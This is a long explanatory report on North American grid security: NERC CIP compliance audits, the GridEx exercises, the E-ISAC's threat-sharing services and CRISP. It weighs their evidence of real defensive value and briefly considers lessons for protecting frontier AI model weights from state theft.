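# GridEx, the E-ISAC and CRISP: exercises and threat-sharing beside compliance audits in grid security, and their use for frontier AI developers

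## Audited rules and voluntary security programs in the electricity sector

Electric utilities in the United States and Canada must follow cybersecurity rules, and auditors check that they do. Many also take part in voluntary security programs that involve no audit. GridEx is a biennial exercise in which utilities rehearse their response to a simulated attack. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) shares threat reports among utilities. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) puts sensors on energy companies' networks and sends the data to government and E-ISAC analysts. Utilities speak well of all three, but it is harder to tell whether the programs stop or limit attacks that would have succeeded despite the audits. That question now interests people outside the electricity industry who want to keep foreign governments from stealing advanced AI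 models.

### Who runs the grid and who writes its rules

Many utilities, power producers and transmission companies own and operate the North American grid. Because their lines connect, one operator's mistake can black out another's customers hundreds of miles away. Federal rules cover the bulk power system, which is roughly the power plants and the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. State commissions regulate the local lines along residential streets, and the federal reliability standards do not apply to those lines, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*.

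Those standards began as a voluntary arrangement. On November 9, 1965, a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, and federal investigators advised the industry to adopt reliability measures voluntarily. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) grew out of that advice, and for over thirty years it had no power to compel compliance. In response to the blackout of August 14, 2003, the largest the grid had suffered, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which called for an organization to write and enforce mandatory standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC for this role in 2006.

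FERC is an independent US agency. NERC is a not-for-profit corporation that covers the US, Canada and a small part of Mexico, an area with nearly 400 million people. NERC writes the standards, and once FERC approves them, they bind every company on NERC's register. A team of specialists drafts each standard, and ten groups, including generators, transmission operators and large customers, vote on it. It needs a supermajority before it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC, so the companies that will be audited have a large say in what auditors may ask of them. FERC can refuse a standard or order NERC to write one.

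More than 80 reliability standards were in force in August 2023, when FERC last updated its explainer, some on matters as routine as keeping trees off transmission lines. Thirteen dealt with cybersecurity. Together with a standard on physical security, they make up the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008, and NERC has revised them many times since.

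### What a compliance audit checks

A CIP compliance audit is a periodic check of whether a company can show that it met each requirement that applied to it. Six regional entities, each covering its own part of the continent, conduct most of these audits under NERC's supervision, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. FERC staff also lead several audits each year and publish the lessons, most recently on October 13, 2026.

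The CIP standards cover computers whose failure or misuse would disturb the grid within 15 minutes. Nearly all of these are operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment such as breakers and turbines. Email and billing run on information technology (IT), the office network, most of which the standards don't cover. Each company sorts its own covered systems into high, medium and low impact, and higher-impact systems face stricter rules. A control center that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid counts as medium impact. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that some companies miscalculated this total because they left out small generators on local lines. The auditors had found operators with more than 500 such sites and a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to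 the megawatt.

Auditors mainly review evidence, and a published tool lists beforehand what they will want from the company. For this reason, Lew Folkerth, a consultant at one of the regional entities, compares the process to an "open-book test" in ReliabilityFirst's *How to Excel at a CIP Audit* (2023). The auditors seek "reasonable assurance", a government auditing term for enough relevant and reliable evidence to support a conclusion, which is a lower standard than proof. They read policies and logs, interview the staff who do the work, and may watch a live demonstration. For some requirements, they check only a sample. An unscheduled audit can start on ten business days' notice.

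The auditors then record a finding for each requirement. ReliabilityFirst's *More about Compliance Monitoring* lists the possible findings as no finding, potential noncompliance, an enforcement action already open, and not applicable. Potential noncompliance means that the team could not get reasonable assurance of compliance, so a company with decent defenses but bad records can receive this finding. Auditors may also make recommendations, or note an "area of concern" where a company complies today but may not continue to, or where its controls may not protect its systems well. In 2025, FERC's staff concluded that most of the processes they had examined met the mandatory requirements, but that potential noncompliance and security risks remained.

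Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, though FERC and NERC reserve the highest for egregious cases, such as a violation that sets off a cascading blackout. The regional entity assesses the risk, NERC reviews the result, and FERC can approve the penalty, change it or send it back. FERC notes that by law a penalty must bear a "reasonable relation" to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it. The penalty can be zero. In a Texas case summarized by the law firm White & Case, FERC let a zero penalty stand for an unnamed company that had been in violation since July 2016 and had still not finished fixing the problem in September 2019. The company had drafted a compliance process, set up a committee and trained its staff.

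### The ISAC idea and the three voluntary programs

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body through which the firms in one sector exchange threat information. The idea comes from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, described an ISAC's work as gathering, analyzing, sanitizing and disseminating reports of threats and intrusions. Sanitizing means removing whatever would identify the victim, and few companies would report a break-in to their competitors without that step.

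The directive seems to have provided for a single center. The Office of Justice Programs' summary, *Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure*, refers to "the" center, which was to pass private companies' information both to industry and to a threat-assessment office at the FBI. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government instead asked each critical sector to set up its own. The banks organized early, and the telecommunications companies had an ISAC by the start of 2000.

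The electricity sector's information sharing and analysis center, the E-ISAC, was set up in 1999 at the Department of Energy's request, according to HSToday. NERC runs it and pays for it with charges on the industry, which are passed on to customers. Companies share information with it voluntarily, although NERC's standards separately require them to report certain incidents. NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024) put the membership at about 1,800 owners, operators and partner organizations.

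This arrangement is awkward because a utility that reports a break-in to the E-ISAC is telling a branch of NERC, the organization that could penalize it. The E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* says that a strict code of conduct keeps the E-ISAC separate from NERC's enforcement staff.

GridEx began in November 2011 with 75 organizations (NERC, 2012), and the E-ISAC now runs it every two years. Participation is voluntary (Daily Energy Insider, *More than 6,000 stakeholders participate in NERC grid security exercise*). The organizers supply the scenario and each organization supplies its own players, who mostly take part from their usual desks, so a utility's main expense is staff time. The eighth exercise took place in November 2025, and the next is due in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

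CRISP grew out of a Department of Energy pilot in the early 2010s. The department and the industry share the cost, the E-ISAC manages the program, and companies that choose to join pay a fee. Participating companies supply more than 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*. CRISP's sensors monitor the companies' IT networks, which are largely outside the scope of a CIP audit.

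### Activity and real defense

All of these programs have impressive figures for activity, such as attendance, membership, alerts sent and participants' satisfaction. *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that more than 370 organizations took part in the 2025 GridEx, up from just over 250 two years before. The E-ISAC has 1,800 members and partners, and an electric cooperative leader called it "the gold standard" in a 2023 satisfaction survey. CRISP has its 75 percent figure. These measures are useful because a program needs participants to protect anyone. But a utility can take part in GridEx and change nothing afterwards, or receive an alert and never read it.

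A security program provides real defense if it changes what happens when someone attacks, in at least one of four ways. It can help prevent the attack, detect the intruder sooner, contain the damage, or speed recovery. For example, it might contain the damage by prompting a utility to cut the link between its office network and its control systems before the intruder crosses it, or speed recovery so that power returns in hours instead of days. There is little evidence of what would have happened without a program, because an attack that failed early may leave no public trace and companies seldom publish the details of one that succeeded.

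Detection is probably the easiest of the four to measure, because it can be measured by how long intruders stay before they are found. Kovacs mentions that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, breached a small public utility in Massachusetts and stayed for 300 days. A program shown to cut such stays to thirty days would be clearly valuable.

Much of the evidence is stronger than a count of participants but weaker than a record of a prevented attack. If an exercise shows that a utility's backup phones do not reach its control room, and the utility replaces them, it will probably recover faster in the next emergency, though this can't be confirmed until then. Such a repair is some evidence that the exercise helped, and stronger evidence if the phones later worked in a real emergency. Testimonials are weaker evidence. The E-ISAC quotes a security specialist at one company who credits its data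 analysis with "a significant reduction in incidents". This is a claim about outcomes, but it comes from one unnamed partner in a physical security program, gives no figure, and appears in a guide meant to attract members.

The number of requirements a company meets in an audit is also a measure of activity. It is evidence of effective defense only if companies that meet the requirements suffer fewer intrusions, detect them faster, or recover from them sooner.

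NERC's charges to the utilities that fund it will reach $153 million a year by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. In the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), three groups of public power companies asked for "demonstrable value, not simply expanded activity". They also asked whether NERC's spending on threat intelligence duplicates the work of federal agencies. But the outcomes they suggest tracking, such as better analytical insight and higher-quality data, could improve even if no intrusions were prevented.

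### Model weights as a target

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the files that store them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its developer's safeguards. This makes the weights an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. A government that wants some assurance that AI companies can resist such theft could write security standards and order audits against them, or it could set up exercises, a threat-sharing center and network monitoring. It could also do both, as the United States has for electricity. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, a threat-sharing center for AI.

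Only part of the grid's experience applies to AI developers. Much of what players practice in GridEx is restoring power, but a developer can't undo the theft of its weights, because the thief still has a copy. Developers therefore depend much less on recovery and almost entirely on keeping intruders out or detecting them while the files are still being copied out. Weights are also stored on IT systems, such as servers and cloud systems, while the CIP standards concentrate on the OT that moves breakers and turbines. AI developers can probably learn most from how utilities have dealt with patient, state-backed intruders on ordinary office networks, where CIP auditors spend little of their time.

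## How a GridEx exercise is run and what it has changed

GridEx has two parts. During the two days of Distributed Play, utilities and their partners respond to the simulated attack. On the third day, senior industry and government leaders meet for the Executive Tabletop to discuss decisions that no single company could make.

In ArmorText's 2025 podcast *From Simulation to Application*, Jesse Sythe, who manages GridEx at the E-ISAC, recalled that the first exercise had no number because the organizers didn't know there would be another. That first exercise dealt only with cyberattacks. GridEx II added physical attacks in 2013, and GridEx III added the effects on grid operations. Since GridEx IV in 2017, the exercise has tried to involve whole organizations, from control-room operators to press staff.

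Many utilities already run their own drills, which rehearse narrow tasks with specific outcomes. Sythe sees GridEx instead as a way to practice coordination between departments that rarely work together, and between a utility and the outsiders it would need in a crisis, such as the police, gas suppliers and telephone companies.

### Writing the scenario

The E-ISAC begins by gathering volunteers from the industry and the national laboratories. Sythe asks them what worries them, both now and over the next three to ten years. For the last couple of rounds, he has also brought in teams from every reliability coordinator in North America. A reliability coordinator watches over the grid across a wide area and can direct the utilities within it. These conversations produce a storyline and a master scenario events list, which is a schedule of what goes wrong and when. The E-ISAC divides the story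 into stages called moves. GridEx VII, in 2023, ran from Move 0 to Move 4.

Planners tell players the story through injects, which are pieces of simulated news or data. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells hydropower, had more than 120 players in GridEx VI in 2021. One inject that WAPA has published warned them of attackers whose goal was "disruption of the power grid in the WAPA area."

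An inject is a problem that the planners give players, who decide how to respond. For example, a utility's control-room operator might learn that a breaker has opened at a substation for no obvious reason. Twenty minutes later, the company's network team hears about a strange login on an engineer's laptop. Each would ordinarily be a minor nuisance, but the planners want to see whether the operator and the network team talk to each other, how long that takes them, and whether anyone thinks to call the police, the reliability coordinator or the E-ISAC. The next inject might be a rumor on social media that the whole county is about to lose power, which the communications staff have to answer before anyone knows whether it is true.

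Players often ask whether the scenario is realistic. Sythe says that almost every inject in GridEx VIII either copied a real event or went slightly further than one. Some of the events had happened to E-ISAC members, and others had happened overseas or in other industries. The planners invented an enemy with enough money and organization to do many of these things at once. That seems a fair description of a state attacker, but nobody knows how likely the combination is, even if each part is realistic. Security Magazine (2021) described GridEx scenarios as designed to overwhelm even the best-prepared utilities.

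The E-ISAC can't write injects about a particular company's substations, so each participating organization appoints planners to adapt the material. Some utilities can spare more than twenty people for this and spend a year on it, while others have one person who, in Sythe's words, "might also wear five hats". According to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025), a cybersecurity training company's registration page, a control cell in the Washington area manages the exercise and collects lessons during play. But what players face depends mostly on the local planners. NERC seems to have learned this early, since the first recommendation on Distributed Play in its *GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) was for lead planners to be more proactive.

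### Two days at a North Dakota cooperative

*Controlled chaos* (Fladhammer, 2025) follows GridEx VIII at Minnkota, a cooperative that generates and transmits power in North Dakota and Minnesota. Smaller cooperatives own Minnkota and deliver its electricity to homes. Fladhammer wrote the article for Minnkota's own magazine, so the tone is cheerful, but it is unusually specific about what people did.

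Minnkota's planners began work in January for an exercise in November. They took the E-ISAC's narrative and list of possible injects, then asked specialists from across the company to work out the details for Minnkota's equipment and territory. By the morning of the exercise, they had more than 100 players, about 30 of them from the member cooperatives.

In the scenario, a fictional hostile country called Crimsonia attacked the North American grid amid rising international tension. Its hackers released two pieces of malware, Icy Gunk and Group Think, while other agents spread false information and organized physical attacks. The scenario also involved the soccer World Cup, which was due in North America the following summer. Minnkota's players also had to deal with supply shortages and with attackers who used chainsaws on power equipment, as had really happened to some of the cooperatives.

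Theresa Allard, one of the two organizers, sent out the injects and tried to keep the players under some pressure without overwhelming them. Problems arrived faster than teams could resolve them. Communication systems failed, so staff who would normally email the control center had to find another way to reach it. A communications specialist from one of the member cooperatives found it hard to follow several crises at once, but thought this made the training useful.

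Minnkota had also invited outsiders, including a county emergency management office, a state intelligence center, a neighboring utility, the regional grid operator and the Grand Forks Air Force Base. In earlier rounds, Allard said, players might have said they would call the county's emergency managers without actually calling. This time they called the managers, who were in the building.

That is a small change, but it is the kind GridEx is good for. A response plan can list a phone number for years without anyone discovering that it is out of date, or that the person who answers does not know what the utility wants. Calling the number reveals either problem, which an auditor who checks only that the plan exists and includes the number will probably miss.

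At the end the players held a "hotwash", an immediate debriefing. They also wrote what they had noticed on more than 80 "Aha!" cards. Allard called many of the items "very achievable" and mentioned documentation, coordination and clearer criteria. The planners meant to turn the items into tasks by January. If Minnkota then completed those tasks, that would show the two days had made a difference, but utilities rarely publish this information.

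### The executives' day

In 2017, about 6,500 people took part in GridEx IV, but only 42 joined its Executive Tabletop. The tabletop has lately centered on the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) and the Energy Government Coordinating Council, which represents the government. The ESCC, led by utility chief executives, is the industry's main link to the federal government in a national emergency. Together, the two councils try to align the priorities and public statements of industry and government. The ESCC also passes on what the industry needs and helps arrange mutual aid, in which utilities lend one another crews and equipment.

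The 2023 tabletop had four acts. According to Daily Energy Insider, it exposed problems including how to keep voice and data links working, how to run the grid when energy markets are down for a long time, and how the federal governments and the industry would coordinate in a crisis of that size. These are problems for executives because they involve money and authority. For example, a control-room operator can't decide how generators will be paid when the market is down.

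Sythe also said that planners repeatedly see utilities and officials who have worked together through many hurricanes mistakenly assume that they could do the same after an attack. The exercises usually show that they couldn't. After a storm, repair crews can go in as soon as it is safe, but after a shooting at a substation, the police may want to preserve evidence, and the attackers may still be nearby. Officials may also have secret information about the attackers that they can't share with the repair crews.

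### Drones and defense sites in GridEx VIII

NERC published the lessons from the 2025 tabletop in March 2026. They were mostly about the limits of what a utility can do alone. In one scenario, several drones attacked the switchyard of a nuclear power station and a transformer station. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, a trade-press summary, the attacks led to "extensive load shed", meaning operators had to cut off many customers to keep the rest of the grid stable.

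American utilities have few legal ways to stop such an attack. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft and makes few exceptions to its rules against interfering with one. Utilities may watch drones near their sites and learn what normal traffic looks like. But as NERC's spokeswoman Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive, they can engage a drone "only after they are safely on the ground, which is often too late." Participants in the exercise also complained that agencies give different guidance on which detection equipment is legal. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to work with the industry to identify technology that utilities may lawfully use, and to clarify what help the government would provide in an attack.

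The annual US defense act signed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, gave state and local police wider powers to detect, track and stop dangerous drones. GridEx almost certainly didn't produce this change, because Congress had been working on the act long before the exercise and NERC published its recommendations only the following March. GridEx may have strengthened the case for further powers, such as the permission the utilities' trade association is still seeking for companies to intercept drones themselves.

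ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports two other recommendations. NERC wanted military bases to work with utilities to establish how much power defense sites need and what could interrupt it. This matters most when operators are shedding load and must choose which lines to cut, because a utility that doesn't know what a line supplies may black out something the armed forces need. Minnkota's invitation to the Grand Forks base was a small local version of this idea. NERC also wanted the reliability coordinators and the ESCC to improve how they communicate so that they could stay in touch during a large emergency.

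Most of this advice depends on people outside the electricity industry or on cooperation between many organizations, so it is much less likely to lead to quick results than a reminder to update passwords. For example, an exercise organizer can tell the Federal Aviation Administration that its rules leave substations exposed, but cannot change the rules.

### How many people take part

SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) gives the fullest attendance figures for GridEx VIII, 378 organizations and over 28,000 people. SkySafe sells drone detection and treats NERC's advice on drones as a "market signal", but it has no obvious reason to misstate the attendance.

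| Exercise | Year | Organizations | People | People per organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx | 2011 | 75 | no figure | no figure |
| GridEx IV | 2017 | about 450 | 6,500 | 14 |
| GridEx VII | 2023 | 252 | more than 15,000 | 60 |
| GridEx VIII | 2025 | 378 | more than 28,000 | 74 |

The rules for registering changed between rounds, so the drop from 450 organizations to 252 doesn't necessarily mean that utilities lost interest. In the last column, the average organization seems to have brought four times as many people in 2023 as in 2017, probably because people were counted differently.

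NERC estimated the 2023 figure by extrapolating from the answers of 70 organizations, but NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* gave it as "more than 15,000 participants" without that qualification. The estimate is too high if organizations with big, enthusiastic teams were more likely to answer. The 2025 total would have the same weakness if NERC calculated it the same way.

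The count of organizations is more trustworthy, and it has grown recently because the E-ISAC made it easier to join. Many small utilities had seen how much planning material GridEx VII involved and decided they didn't have time. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes the two simpler options that the E-ISAC offered in 2025 in response. GridEx-in-a-Box is a shortened live exercise with two brief scenarios, one cyber and one physical, and ready-made injects that a utility can choose from to suit its systems. The tabletop package is a slide deck with notes for the discussion leader. One person can run it in about half a day, with little preparation.

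It succeeded at least in recruitment, as participation by small and medium utilities rose 70 percent. *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*, from NRECA, the national association of electric cooperatives, reports that 77 cooperatives took part, up from 35 in 2023. Those 42 additional cooperatives account for a third of the overall growth. The association also offered its members another way to take part, a tabletop discussion held alongside the main event on the platform they already used to share threat information.

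The total counts a utility that puts 100 people through two days of simulated attacks the same as one whose manager talks four colleagues through some slides, so growth in attendance is a poor measure of how much practice the industry had. The second utility may still get more out of the exercise, since a small utility with no practiced plan has more to learn.

### What became of the recommendations

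The follow-up to GridEx VII is the easiest to trace. Over several rounds, Sythe had seen the executives' normal ways of coordinating begin to fail whenever a scenario knocked out mobile phones or the internet. The executives met again in late March 2024 and agreed on NERC's recommendations. They had to settle mundane matters such as a directory of satellite phone numbers, a backup for a hotline, and who would pay for spare data links. Manny Cancel, then the E-ISAC's chief executive, told reporters that lessons were useless unless people acted on them.

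The E-ISAC and the ESCC then spent about six months evaluating communications technology with two consulting firms. By 2025, more than a year after the exercise, they had worked out processes to give the industry's leaders several alternatives when both their main and backup channels fail. This is good evidence that GridEx can lead to action, because the same weakness appeared repeatedly, somebody took responsibility for it, and the leaders' arrangements changed. The evidence would be stronger if the alternatives were known to work under strain, and GridEx VIII gave the industry a chance to find out. One of its formal objectives was to document the state of communications technology and find where it needed strengthening.

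After that exercise, NERC again recommended improving communication. The repetition may partly reflect a failure to improve, but the recommendations address different problems. In 2023 the executives lacked dependable equipment. In 2025 NERC was concerned with the processes that connect the reliability coordinators to the ESCC. Even with a working satellite phone, someone may not know whom to call, or may reach a person who isn't authorized to make decisions.

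Communication has nonetheless been a concern throughout the series. GridEx III, in 2015, aimed to improve it, and after GridEx IV, NERC wanted future exercises to focus more on communication with outside organizations. Eight years later, Minnkota's organizers were pleased that they had actually called the county. Some repetition is inevitable because each exercise brings in new people and simulates attacks on the phones again, but the advice would presumably have changed by now if the industry had fixed the problem.

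The scenario for GridEx IV, in 2017, included a pandemic, and many utilities turned out to have an inadequate pandemic plan or none. Sythe, who worked at a utility then, remembers colleagues dismissing the pandemic as "the exercise flu", something that would probably never happen. He believes the exercise was among the industry's most important preparations for Covid-19, which arrived just over two years later.

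This is better evidence than most, because a real emergency followed. A utility that wrote a pandemic plan in 2018 because of GridEx would have had a head start in March 2020 on problems such as keeping control-room crews apart. But the account comes from Sythe, who runs the program, and he didn't say how many utilities wrote plans or whether they did better than those that hadn't taken part. With about 450 organizations in the exercise and many outside it, somebody could have made that comparison, and it would have been the best test of GridEx anyone is likely to get.

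The history of the Cyber Mutual Assistance program is less clear. The program extends mutual aid to computers by keeping a pool of cyber experts ready to help other electric companies after a major attack. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII simulation exercise tests electric power industry’s response to threats* credits the ESCC with supporting its establishment. The program already existed when NERC reviewed GridEx IV, since Daily Energy Insider reported at the time that NERC advised continuing to promote it. GridEx therefore helped to publicize the program. GridEx III may also have helped to inspire it, but the ESCC's role is better documented.

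The evidence that GridEx VI helped its participants is little more than officials' word. Representatives of NERC and the federal government said in 2022 that the exercise had helped participants prepare for the threats they then faced, as RTO Insider's *NERC* reported. They may be right, but people who have just organized a large exercise tend to judge it favorably.

GridEx itself has changed. The simpler packages of 2025 were based on recommendations from earlier rounds, according to the American Public Power Association, and the report on GridEx VIII set out improvements for GridEx IX in 2027. Other industries have adopted the format. The natural gas industry held its first national tabletop drill in 2022, and the water industry's ISAC has started a regional exercise. Sythe also pointed to joint exercises among energy, telecommunications and finance companies. An attack that starts in one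 of these industries could easily spread to the others, so the electricity industry benefits when its suppliers also practice.

### How much the evidence can bear

GridEx takes place inside hundreds of organizations at once, which makes it hard to study. In 2023 the E-ISAC could not observe what happened inside them, so it relied on a survey afterwards, which 82 of the 252 participating organizations answered. The other 170 may have been too busy fixing the problems they had found, or may have done nothing and been reluctant to report it.

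Surveys also tend to measure whether people liked the exercise. After GridEx III, 62 percent of respondents told NERC that it had met their expectations "very well", and the other 38 percent said "well". Because all the answers were favorable, they can't distinguish utilities that learned a great deal from those that only found the exercise interesting.

Sythe observed that the organizations with full support from their chief executive learned and improved the most. Some chief executives let planners make deepfakes of them for the exercise. Sythe concludes that utilities get out of GridEx what they put into it. He may be right, but a chief executive who fully supports the exercise probably also pays for good security the rest of the year, so the company might have improved as much without GridEx. To find out whether GridEx made the difference, researchers would need to follow similar utilities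 that did and didn't take part, and check whether the problems found in one round were still there in the next.

There is also some tension between using GridEx for practice and using it for compliance. Allard, who helped to run Minnkota's exercise, is the cooperative's compliance manager, and a utility can count a GridEx toward the CIP requirement to test its response plans. Nothing is wrong with that, and it gives a reluctant company a reason to take part, but the company may then do only enough to satisfy the requirement.

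A more basic limit is that players learn from an inject that malware is on the network, so they don't have to notice it themselves, which is the hardest part of the job. The exercise can then test whether the utility isolates the right machines and calls the right people, and how it would restore power. It is a much weaker test of whether the utility would have found the intruder, and none of the six objectives of GridEx VIII concerned how quickly anyone would. GridEx is therefore best suited to improving containment and recovery. Those matter a great deal to a grid operator, since the public will judge an attack largely by how long the power is out.

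Exercises on real equipment can test detection. The Department of Energy's Liberty Eclipse, held in October 2023, put a red team of attackers against a blue team of defenders from utilities. The commercial-grade equipment was not connected to the wider grid, so the attackers could do things that nobody would allow in a working substation. Utilities brought their own hardware and security tools. After each period of attack, the red team explained what it had done and compared that with what the defenders had seen, according to *3 Lessons Learned from the Liberty Eclipse Exercise and GridEx VII* by Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring tools for industrial systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also run tests on real equipment, on Plum Island in New York.

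The exercise is valuable because, after each attack, the defenders can compare what the red team did with what they noticed. If the red team took over three machines and the defenders noticed one, they know their tools missed two, and they can adjust the tools and try again. This result doesn't depend on asking participants whether the exercise met their expectations. GridEx players don't get this kind of result because nobody actually breaks into their systems during the exercise.

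But hands-on tests need special equipment, skilled attackers and a safe place to work, so they can't include hundreds of organizations at once. They also leave out most of the people GridEx is for. A red team can show an engineer that the monitoring missed an intrusion, but it won't reveal that the chief executive has no working phone, or that the utility and the local air base have never discussed which power lines the base depends on.

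## How threat reports move through the E-ISAC

In GridEx, the planners tell players about the intruder. In a real attack, a utility has to find the intruder itself unless another utility has already found the same one and shared what it saw. The E-ISAC exists to make that sharing work. It relies on someone at one company noticing something odd and someone at another company acting on the report.

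### From a strange login to a report

Suppose a utility's network team finds one morning that someone logged in to an engineer's account at 2:40 a.m. from a rented server abroad, while the engineer was asleep. The intruder used the company's VPN (virtual private network), which lets staff reach the office network from outside. The team also sees in the logs that someone tried common passwords on eleven other accounts and failed. No customer has lost power, and the team doesn't yet know what the intruder did after getting in.

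In its guide for members, the E-ISAC asks for reports of suspicious activity, including phishing, malware, outsiders scanning a network for weak points, and "unexplained authentication attempts" on remote-access systems. It asks members to send what they know at once, even if it is incomplete, and fill in the rest later.

The team could report by email or through the E-ISAC's member website (the portal), where companies can post with or without their names. The E-ISAC recommends either for routine matters, and automated feeds for large, continuous flows of data. It wants companies to phone its watch team, which answers day and night, about any incident still under way, so an intruder who may still be inside the network is a good reason to call.

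A useful report gives the time of the login, the systems affected, any weakness the intruder exploited, and the address of the rented server. The address is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that other companies can search for in their own records. The E-ISAC also asks how the attacker worked and suggests that members describe this using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. An analyst can match reports from two utilities more easily if both use the same term for the same method.

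A utility that shares information with the E-ISAC must still file any report the law requires. Under CIP-008, the incident-reporting standard, a utility must notify the E-ISAC and the federal authorities within one hour of determining that an attack has compromised certain grid control systems. A strange login on an office VPN would probably fall outside that standard, so the E-ISAC would hear about it only if the utility chose to report it.

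### What the analysts add and remove

An analyst who receives the report would first try to identify the server. If its address belongs to a large cloud company, thousands of innocent people may share it, and a warning to block it could do more harm than the intruder has. The analyst can then compare the report with those of other members and consult the E-ISAC's contacts in the intelligence agencies. If two other utilities saw the same server last week, the odd login looks like part of a campaign against the industry, which no single utility could have known from its own logs.

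Before the warning goes to other members, the E-ISAC removes anything that identifies the victim, unless the victim agrees to be named. Deleting the name is not enough, because a bulletin about "a cooperative in northern Minnesota that has just replaced its billing system" would identify the cooperative to many readers. Other utilities most need the server's address and the attacker's method, which seldom identify the victim. But some useful details, such as an unusual piece of equipment that the attacker exploited, may point to the few companies that own it.

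The last step before release is to limit who else may see the information. The E-ISAC follows the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that security teams worldwide use. The sender chooses the label, and anyone who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first.

| Label | Who may see the information | How it might apply to the VPN report |
|---|---|---|
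| TLP:RED | Only the people in the exchange | The victim's full logs, which it discusses with one analyst |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | How the intruder moved around inside the network |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need it | A warning for small utilities whose networks the recipient looks after |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The server's address and the attacker's method |
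| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice on protecting a VPN |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, so they work only as long as recipients respect them. A stricter label makes the attacker less likely to learn what the defenders know, but it also keeps the warning from some people who could use it. For example, many small utilities pay a contractor to watch their networks. AMBER lets a company inform its clients, but on a literal reading it doesn't let a utility inform the contractor that serves it. A careful utility would have to ask permission, which takes time.

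### What the receiving utility has to do

The other members now receive a bulletin, a machine-readable indicator, or both. These don't protect a utility until someone there acts on them, first by searching its VPN logs for the server's address. The search is possible only if the utility keeps logs and they go back far enough. If the address appears, the utility has to find out which account the intruder used, disable it, and check where else the intruder went. If it doesn't appear, the utility can just block the address.

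Blocking one address is quick, but the attacker can rent another server for a few dollars. Advice about the attacker's method stays useful longer. Here, the advice might be to require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device, for every remote login. That would stop most attackers who have only a password, whatever server they use. A small utility would need weeks to set this up, and may need to buy something to do it.

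Some sites lack the equipment to look for an indicator, and mandatory standards can make voluntary sharing more useful to them. In March 2026, FERC issued a final rule on CIP-003-11, a standard for low-impact systems. The standard covers detecting malicious communications to or between sites that have such systems and an outside connection, and protecting remote users' login information in transit (Federal Register, 2026). NERC's board had another standard, on monitoring traffic inside a company's own network, on its agenda for adoption that June. A utility that installs monitoring equipment to meet an audit requirement can also use it to search for the indicators the E-ISAC sends.

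### What goes into each service and what comes out

The VPN report traveled by phone and bulletin, but the E-ISAC also runs services that work differently.

| Service | What goes in | What comes out | What the member must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | Members' posts and analysts' findings | Bulletins and notifications | Read them and decide what applies |
| ESSIX | Indicators and portal bulletins | An automated feed into the member's security tools | Connect the feed and investigate matches |
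| VISOR | Public data on systems visible from the internet | A report on the member's own exposed systems | Repair them or take them offline |
| Bulk physical-security data | Members' spreadsheets of incidents | Trends, comparisons and risk assessments | Change how it protects its sites |

ESSIX, the Electricity Sector Security Information eXchange, saves members from copying addresses out of bulletins by hand. It uses two common standards: STIX, a format for describing threats so that software can read them, and TAXII, a method for sending the descriptions between computers. With ESSIX, a utility could have the rented server's address in its monitoring tools before anyone opened the bulletin. The utility still has to decide whether its tools should block each new address automatically or only raise an alarm. Automatic blocking is faster, but a wrongly listed address could cut off a supplier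 or the utility's own staff.

Through VISOR, the E-ISAC looks for members' weaknesses without waiting for a victim to come forward. It uses search services such as Shodan and Censys, which continually catalog the devices that anyone can reach over the internet. Attackers use these services too. The E-ISAC searches them for members' outdated software and insecure settings. If a problem is serious enough, an analyst confirms that the system is still online and sends the member a report with advice on fixing it. Before anyone broke in, the utility in the example could have learned from a VISOR report that its VPN was running old software. The report would not have revealed a stolen password, because the theft isn't visible from outside.

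The bulk data program covers physical crime, such as gunfire, cut wires, theft and drones over substations. Members send a spreadsheet every week or month, which is too slow for warnings but adequate for spotting patterns. A company might learn that thieves cut its fences far more often than its neighbors' and decide to spend its security money on the sites where the fences were cut. But comparisons can mislead when utilities record different things. A utility that records every broken padlock will seem to have more crime than one that records only shootings.

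### Bulletins and NERC alerts

Companies do not have to respond to E-ISAC bulletins. NERC also issues three levels of formal alert. Level 1 alerts are for information only. Level 2 alerts recommend actions, and Level 3 alerts, which need approval from NERC's board, set out actions that NERC considers essential. Companies that receive a Level 2 or Level 3 alert must report back to NERC on what they have done. Alerts are not reliability standards, which take far longer to write.

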